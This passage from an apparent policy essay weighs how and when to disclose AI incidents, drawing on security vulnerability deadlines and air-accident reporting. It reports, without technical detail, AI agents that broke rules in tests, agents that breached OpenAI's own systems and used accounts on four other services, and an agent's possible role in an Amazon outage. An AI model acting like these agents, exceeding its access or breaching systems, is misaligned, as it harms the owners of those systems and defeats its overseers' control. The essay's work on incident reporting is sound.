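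If a lower threshold required developers to report every time an agent broke a rule in a test, a small state office would receive far more reports than it could read. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by asking for very little information about most events and requiring detailed reports only for serious ones. They also point out that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose face more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring all companies to report would reduce that disadvantage.

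Confidentiality makes people more candid, but it can leave the public no better informed. If Amazon had sent its internal report on the December outage to a confidential government system, the public would still have needed a leak to learn of Kiro's possible role. NASA partly avoids this problem by regularly publishing warnings about the hazards it finds. The American state laws provide only for anonymized yearly summaries, and there are so few frontier developers that officials may have to remove nearly everything useful to hide a company's identity.

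### Private notice with a publication deadline

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is computer security's compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. The maker gets time to fix the flaw but can't keep it secret by ignoring the report. Wiz followed a much faster version with Moltbook, which took two days.

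The deadline also reduces the advantage of rushing to publish. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of contacting the maker, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The team gets public credit for an early discovery without having to rush out an account of it. ESET could similarly have announced PromptLock at once and published its analysis two weeks later, giving NYU time to come forward.

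The practice would need some changes for most AI incidents. Someone who finds a software flaw can usually demonstrate it, so publication is a credible threat even if the maker denies everything. A user with a chatbot screenshot often can't prove the claim, and the company may prefer to let the deadline pass. The user could still send the company the conversation's ID, ask it to check the claim, and later publish the claim with the date of the request. Readers would then know that the company had been able to check and hadn't answered.

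Wei and Heim also note that harmful behavior in a language model is a matter of probability and is harder to remove than a software flaw, which a company can patch. A complete fix may never come, so the publication date shouldn't depend on one. A long deadline is also unsuitable when people are already at risk. Hugging Face, for example, needed to tell its users to replace their access tokens within days.

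### A quick notice or a full report

Air accident investigators deal with the same tension by publishing twice. The US National Transportation Safety Board usually issues a preliminary report about a month after a crash. It describes what investigators have established, such as the weather, the flight path and the condition of the wreckage, and generally leaves out the cause. The final report, which gives the probable cause, often takes more than a year.

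OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face show what a company might have said under different deadlines. The deadlines in the table run from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, and the entries are based on what OpenAI had made public by each date. OpenAI may have known more privately.

| Time allowed | Date | What OpenAI had disclosed | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | July 23 | Its models were responsible | Main motive was wrong; "pre-release" wrongly suggested that the public would soon get the second model |
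| 15 days | August 4 | The second model was a research prototype; agents had used accounts on four other services | Main motive still wrong; nothing about the breach of OpenAI's own systems |
| 30 days | August 19 | Agents had breached OpenAI's systems first | Main motive still wrong; warning signs from May and June missing |
| 37 days | August 26 | Full technical report, published alongside METR's review | Exact prompt still missing |

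More facts emerged during the four extra weeks, but it took METR's researchers to correct the stated motive. Giving only the company more time might not have helped.

A first notice that followed the aviation model would have left out the motive. This approach works less well when people need to know the cause to protect themselves. If OpenAI had suspected a flaw in software that other developers also used, withholding that suspicion until the investigation ended could have left those developers exposed to the same attack. A company in that position should give its best guess and label it as a guess.

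The Safety Board can also be trusted with the second report because it doesn't build or regulate aircraft, and it can obtain evidence without an airline's invitation. METR had some of that independence, but it needed OpenAI's invitation.
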